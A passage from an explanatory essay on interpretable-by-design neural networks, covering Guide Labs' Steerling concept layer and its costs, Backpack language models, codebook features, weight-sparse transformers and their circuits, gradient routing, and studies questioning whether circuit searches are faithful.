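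When the company removed the residual, concept contribution rose to 100% by definition, even though none of the unnamed concepts had been named. The model became so much less capable that the company put the residual back. So the residual had contributed something useful that the two concept parts had not learned.

The named and unnamed parts also became harder to separate. Their measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training, then rose to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. Correcting a named concept is less reliable if the unnamed part carries some of the same information.

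Direct edits give better evidence that the names mean something. In one test, researchers added a concept's direction to the activations and rated how strongly the concept appeared in the resulting text, from 0 to 2. After the main training, this scored higher than describing the concept in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59 for quality). The method often failed with less common concepts, and about a third of them never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction.

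A named direction in the layer was therefore not enough to make the model respond to it. Guide Labs had to train that response separately, by rewarding the model for activating the added concept and for choosing words associated with it. The scores then rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. The training made the layer more useful as a control, but the higher scores are weaker evidence about what the concept scores mean when nobody is adding a concept, because the training directly rewarded success on this kind of test.

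### What the layer costs

Guide Labs tested whether a concept layer makes models worse by training two kinds of small model, diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, with and without the layer. For each kind, it varied the number of parameters at four levels of computing power. It concluded that the layer makes models worse by a small amount that stays the same as they scale up.

The comparison is good because the data and training methods were the same. Loss fell faster with increasing computing power in the models with the layer. But Madsen and colleagues point out that this is partly because the smallest of these models started at a disadvantage. The layer made up about 89% of their parameters, leaving few for anything else, compared with only 4% in Steerling.

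Steerling also used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest budget in these experiments. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation. But the curve predicts the loss of models that have the layer. Measuring the layer's effect on loss at this size would require training an otherwise identical model on the same data without it.

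The company instead compared Steerling with models from other developers. The table gives average scores before and after training to follow instructions, on slightly different sets of tests.

| Model | Before (seven tests) | After (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
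| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and 26% below afterwards. The others used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so some gap was likely even without a concept layer. Guide Labs also blames its own choices, including too little mathematics and code in the data and a stage of training that hid too much of the text. It is therefore unclear from the benchmarks how much of the gap the layer caused. The results show that a model with such a layer can match some ordinary models of its size from 2023 and early 2024, though these are far behind the best models of 2026.

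Guide Labs also reports that its measures of interpretability improved with scale. One measure uses Mistral to rate how well a concept's name fits the tokens that the concept's direction most strongly promotes. Steerling averaged 3.81 out of 5, between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. No loss in the main training directly rewarded this match, so the score is some evidence that the directions are related to their names. The models have been released, so an outside group could test the match more strictly with people as judges.

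### What fixes the meaning of a borrowed label

Madsen and colleagues say that each concept's meaning is established before training. This is right in one sense, because the name and description give users a public standard for judging errors, like the purpose that the farmer's programmers could agree on for WOLF. If the concept is "wolves" and its score is high for a passage about tax law, anyone can see that the score is wrong.

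But training uses the annotator's labels, not the concept's public description. Suppose the annotator labels 1,000 chunks "wolves", of which 900 are about wolves and 100 about huskies. A layer that reproduced these labels exactly would have the lowest possible concept loss, even though it would be wrong about 100 chunks by the public description. Training would penalise a layer that correctly rejected the husky chunks, once for each chunk.

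On a theory that bases content on training history, this makes it doubtful that the state means "wolves"; it may instead mean "text that the annotator labels as wolves". When Pat mislabelled borrowers for SmartCredit, we could at least appeal to what Pat was trying to mark. The annotator was trained to reproduce Mistral's tags, so a similar appeal would require an account of what Mistral's own states represent.

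The concept can still be about wolves despite this, just as a child can think about whales despite their parents' mistakes about them. Steerling also has a second source of feedback, because a concept's direction has to help predict the tokens. Passages about wolves tend to contain "pack" and "prey", while passages about huskies contain "sled" and "leash". A direction that promotes the wolf words will predict the husky passages badly, so training on the text can counteract the annotator's mistake. The same pressure to predict tokens can make a state fit its name better, but it also causes leakage, where the state comes to carry useful information that its name doesn't mention.

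Experiments can show which has happened. Researchers could collect chunks on which Steerling's "wolves" score disagrees with the annotator's label, and ask people which of the two fits the description. If the score is usually right, Steerling has learned more than the annotator's habits. Researchers could then apply Harding's criteria, especially by finding passages where the score doesn't fit the description and testing whether correcting it improves the model's predictions. An undesigned state would need the same tests, but here the designers have already supplied the vehicle and the hypothesis.

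### Whose concepts

Someone also has to decide which distinctions to name. About 38% of the Atlas concepts belong to science and 15% to technology, which reflects the documents Guide Labs sampled. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" can share a label for most purposes, but not for a charity that wants to know whether a model treats lost dogs and lost cats differently. The company itself drew up the 38 labels for demographic groups and the 8 for alignment. An auditor who needs a ninth alignment concept can look for it among the unnamed concepts or ask for a new model.

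According to Shani, concepts that people impose are easier to understand, but fixing them too early may merge distinctions that the model would otherwise have learned. Concepts that the model develops may capture more of what it does but may match human categories less well. Shani thinks the right balance depends on the use and complains that designers seldom say which choice they have made.

Naming concepts also doesn't ensure that a model combines them properly. Shani points out that a model with explicit concepts may still combine them through learned associations instead of reusable rules. Steerling's named part is a sum, so it is the same for "The wolf bit the dog" and "The dog bit the wolf" if "wolves", "dogs" and "biting" have the same scores in both. The model can still continue the two sentences differently, but the difference has to come from elsewhere in its activations. "Wolves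 are mammals" and "Wolves are birds" also concern almost the same topics, so a list of topics is a poor guide to what a model represents as true.

In their 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing new words, both for human concepts we want to teach machines and for machine concepts we need to learn. If they are right, even a longer, carefully chosen list of familiar topics will not be enough to understand AI.

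Existing words have sometimes worked well for describing what a network learned, as "generation" did for Hinton's family-tree network and "mine" for Othello-GPT. Steerling gives Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim some support, because it needed three unnamed concepts for every named one, plus a residual. But this could also mean that the library left out many things that English can express, or that the layer learned some of its named concepts badly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to study the unnamed concepts one by one and see how many they could describe in familiar terms. Three-quarters of the layer's concepts therefore still have to be interpreted after training.

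## Networks designed for readable form without assigned meanings

Steerling's designers named concepts before they trained the model. Other engineers design a network so that its working parts are few, separate and easy to trace, but let training determine what those parts represent. Researchers then have to work out what that is.

The farmer's program was still easy to follow after renaming, although nothing in it showed that the rules concerned wolves. An engineer who designs only vehicles hopes training will produce something like this. Like the programmer, she knows which items do the representing and how they combine. She doesn't know what each item is meant to stand for, so she has no agreed standard for calling one wrong, but she also doesn't have to guess which concepts a task needs.

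### Sixteen fixed vectors for each word

In an ordinary transformer, a word's activations depend on everything before it, so editing them can have different effects in different sentences. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model to avoid this. A Backpack gives each word in its vocabulary 16 lists of numbers, called sense vectors, which are the same in every sentence. Its output at position i is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far:

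oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₛ αₛᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₛ

Here C(xⱼ)ₛ is sense s of the word at position j, and the nonnegative weight αₛᵢⱼ determines how much that sense counts. The model scores each possible next word by a weighted sum of the numbers in oᵢ, so every sense contributes separately to every score.

For example, suppose one sense of "wolf" adds 4 to the score for "pack" at full weight, and another subtracts 1. In a nature article, the model might give these senses weights of 0.5 and 0.2, so that "wolf" adds 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a review of a film about Wall Street, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.6, giving −0.2. Only the weights change between the two texts, and a sense that promotes "pack" does so wherever the model uses it, though more strongly in some places than in others.

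Researchers can study a sense by listing the words it promotes most. For "science", one sense promotes "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and another "settled". Nobody assigned these roles, but senses with the same number tend to have similar roles across different words. Sense 3 promotes likely next words, such as "cutter" after "pizza" and "rate" after "interest", while sense 14 of "build" promotes things people build, such as "bridges". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may happen because one small network with shared weights produces the senses of every word.

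Researchers can also use the senses to control the model. After they edited the senses of "MacBook" to associate it with HP, the model wrote about the MacBook as if HP made it. In a limited test, shrinking one sense of words like "CEO" and "nurse" greatly reduced the model's tendency to link those jobs with one gender.

A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted web text about as well as a transformer with 124 million. Nearly all of the extra parameters went into the senses. The Backpack scored higher on a test of predicting words from distant context (37.5% against 34.9%) but lower on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). In a smaller Backpack, increasing the number of senses per word from one to sixteen reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 38.6 to 26.0.

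The weights are much harder to read than the senses, because an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters computes them. A researcher can see that "science" affected a prediction through its "settled" sense, but not why the model gave that sense so much weight. She may also wonder whether the sense represents scientific consensus or only a common phrase, even though she knows exactly which word produces it and what it adds to every score.

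### Activations made from a codebook

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin et al., 2023) restricts a layer's activations instead. The method replaces them with a combination of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list. Suppose a layer has two units, its codes are (3, 4) and (0, 5), and it uses one code at a time. Activations of (2.9, 4.2) and (3.1, 3.9) both become (3, 4), so later layers receive the same input for both. This would prevent a network from encoding information about snow in the difference between muzzle scores of 0.62 and 0.68.

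However, a network can carry a lot of information in its choice of codes. A layer that picks 4 codes from 1,000 has about 41 billion possible combinations, and some of them could indicate snow.

A codebook resembles the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, but it is part of the network. Later layers receive the codes themselves, so which codes are active is a definite fact. Training again from another random start might produce different codes, but they would belong to a different network, whereas a second autoencoder trained on the same network would give a rival description of it.

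People still have to work out what each code represents, because training rewards only good predictions and codes that closely match the original activations. In their survey of interpretable designs, Yutong Gao and colleagues say that the resulting features are often interpretable. But they note that the tests covered fairly small language models and few tasks, so it is unclear how well codebooks work in larger models.

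### Tracing a quotation mark

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while limiting the connections between their parts. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread its representation of one concept across hundreds of units.

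The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every other unit or channel stayed frozen at its average value. In one task, a piece of text in the code opens with either a double or a single quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

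1. The opening mark and the bracket before it form a single token. One channel in the first layer becomes positive for both kinds of opening token. The researchers call it a quote detector.
2. Another channel becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. They call it a quote type classifier.
3. In a later layer, an attention head reads mainly from tokens where the quote detector is positive.
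4. The head copies the quote type from there to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the quote type is +2 at a double mark and zero at every ordinary token. If the head gives 90% of its attention to the opening mark, it passes on 0.9 × 2 = +1.8, and the model closes with a double mark.

The circuit could do the task while the rest of the network was frozen, and removing the circuit severely harmed the model's performance. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Leo Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

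Across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. At a fixed total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because chips are built for dense arithmetic. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this a "terrible cost" that they accept because the circuits are so clean.

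### Nesting depth or bracket density?

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, a later head makes the model produce two closing brackets.

Suppose the model counts each opening bracket as 1, averages over all the tokens, and closes with two brackets if the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes with two. One in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so it closes with one. But two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with a single bracket. Leo Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete network made it. Dense models of similar ability also made this mistake on long lists. The researchers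 could cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list.

The researchers call the average "nesting depth", but "density of opening brackets" better describes what produces it. The average is wrong about long lists if it represents depth. If it represents density, it is right, and the later head is using a poor clue to depth. The wolves and snow example raises the same problem, although here the researchers know how the average arises and what the network does with it. The readable mechanism let them predict when the network would fail, but it did not settle what the average represents.

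The researchers chose three simple-looking circuits to study by hand, and each took about a day. But the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without knowing the task.

### Choosing where a network learns

Engineers can also influence where a network learns something, without changing how it computes its answers. Training normally uses every example to adjust weights throughout the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that gives each example a mask, which determines which parts of the network may learn from it. If an example would change one weight by 0.3 and another by −0.2, a mask of 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second keeps the first change and cancels the second.

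An engineer who routes all wolf photographs to one region of a network knows where the network stored what it learned from them. She has chosen the region and its training data, but this is not quite the same as choosing what the region represents. If every wolf in the photographs stands in snow, the region may learn to detect snow.

A follow-up, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The researchers add two small sets of weights, called adapters, and plan to keep only one. When they detect unwanted behaviour, they block the update to the adapter they will keep and double the update to the other, to keep the overall pressure to learn the same. They can then switch off the second adapter. They don't need to know what its activations represent, but they do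 need to recognise the unwanted behaviour, since examples that escape detection can still affect the adapter they keep.

The interpretability company Goodfire cites gradient routing as an inspiration for its attempts to control what models learn. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in pirate speech, which gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. According to Goodfire, simply removing the pirate directions from each update fails because the model learns the same habit another way. Goodfire says it doesn't want to hard-wire human preconceptions into models, but its approach still depends on interpretation, because the directions need labels before anyone can choose which changes to keep.

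### Circuits that the network may not use

A sparse network, in which each unit has only a few connections, should allow fewer competing explanations of how its parts interact. But researchers still have to decide which parts perform a task, and searching for the smallest circuit can mislead them.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with less benefit on the third. Drori then searched for a circuit that would do the nonsense task of continuing an opening like "When Leo ran," with "is" for a man and "when" for a woman. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. So the search can produce a neat circuit for something the network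 almost certainly never learned to do.

In another task, the model had to continue sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Every sentence used in the search mentioned a man and a woman, so a circuit could answer correctly by either matching the first person's gender or choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the complete model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been relying only on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that got almost all of these sentences wrong. The searches differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

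Labels for individual nodes can be wrong in the same way. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned circuit but not in the complete network, so the label "question detector" was accurate only in the circuit.

One commenter thought the problem was that a search can switch off many important nodes whose effects cancel out, and suggested removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of nodes instead. Drori had set unused nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but later thought that freezing them at their averages might have been more faithful. As Drori says, the results show a flaw in the search rather than in sparse training.

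Leo Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test. In this test, if a researcher claims that two values of a node mean the same thing, swapping them should not change the network's performance. Researchers still need such tests when connections are sparse, though sparsity makes the tests easier to design.

### What a single weight is for

Researchers can avoid choosing a task by testing one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a weight and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one rule applies when the current word is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the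 lost performance returns:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the loss is normally 2.00 and rises to 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02, the recovery is 80%. If restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.09, the recovery there is 10%, so the rule has identified most of the places where the weight matters. A rule must recover at least 75% where it applies and at most 25% elsewhere, and it may apply to at most half of the text.

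The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules held up reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse training produces more parts that people can describe separately. In one unit that detects numbers, the researchers found different rules for different input weights, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The true share of weights with a rule may be higher than they found, because the rules could refer only to patterns of nearby tokens and not, for instance, to whether a phrase describes a person.

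Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a rule identifies when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, the weight with the "import" rule might make one continuation more likely or another less likely. Such a rule alone also cannot show that the weight contributed to a mistake about the world.

### Readable parts in larger networks

Removing weights does not necessarily simplify what a network does. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image networks, then trained them further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, and Zhang's measure of separation between groups doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 after 70% of the weights were removed. But the circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, used about 15% of all nodes in the original network and slightly more after pruning. These circuits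 contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights only because weights were missing throughout the network.

Zhang's result is compatible with that of Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained their models under the restriction instead of removing most of the weights afterwards. But it shows that researchers should measure how many parts a decision needs rather than assume that fewer weights make it simpler. Zhang and Drori also found that removing nodes can make a network amplify the remaining ones, so a few nodes can appear to do work that originally required many more.

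Ordinary networks may offer some of the benefits of a sparse design. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that feedforward units give as sparse a description of an ordinary language model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do. They use these units to trace circuits without redesigning the model. If this works widely, engineers have less reason to accept the drawbacks of sparse training. However, matching the sparsity of autoencoder features doesn't mean that the circuits are as small as those in weight-sparse models.

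Networks designed for readable form remain small. The largest Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues trained has 170 million parameters, and Leo Gao and colleagues struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling is much larger, but its concept layer leaves most of the network as hard to read as an ordinary one, so it doesn't show that fully readable networks can grow as large.

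Leo Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to replace the best dense ones. One of their proposals is to train a sparse model alongside a dense model, with learned maps that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quote type represented in a sparse model's activations from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect.

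Leo Gao and colleagues suggest applying this method to narrow but important subjects, such as deception, rather than to everything a dense model does. This would again be post-hoc interpretation, with the sparse model as a tool, and researchers would have to check that the sparse and dense models work in the same way. Gao and colleagues also recognise that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A network made entirely of readable parts could then still be too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole.
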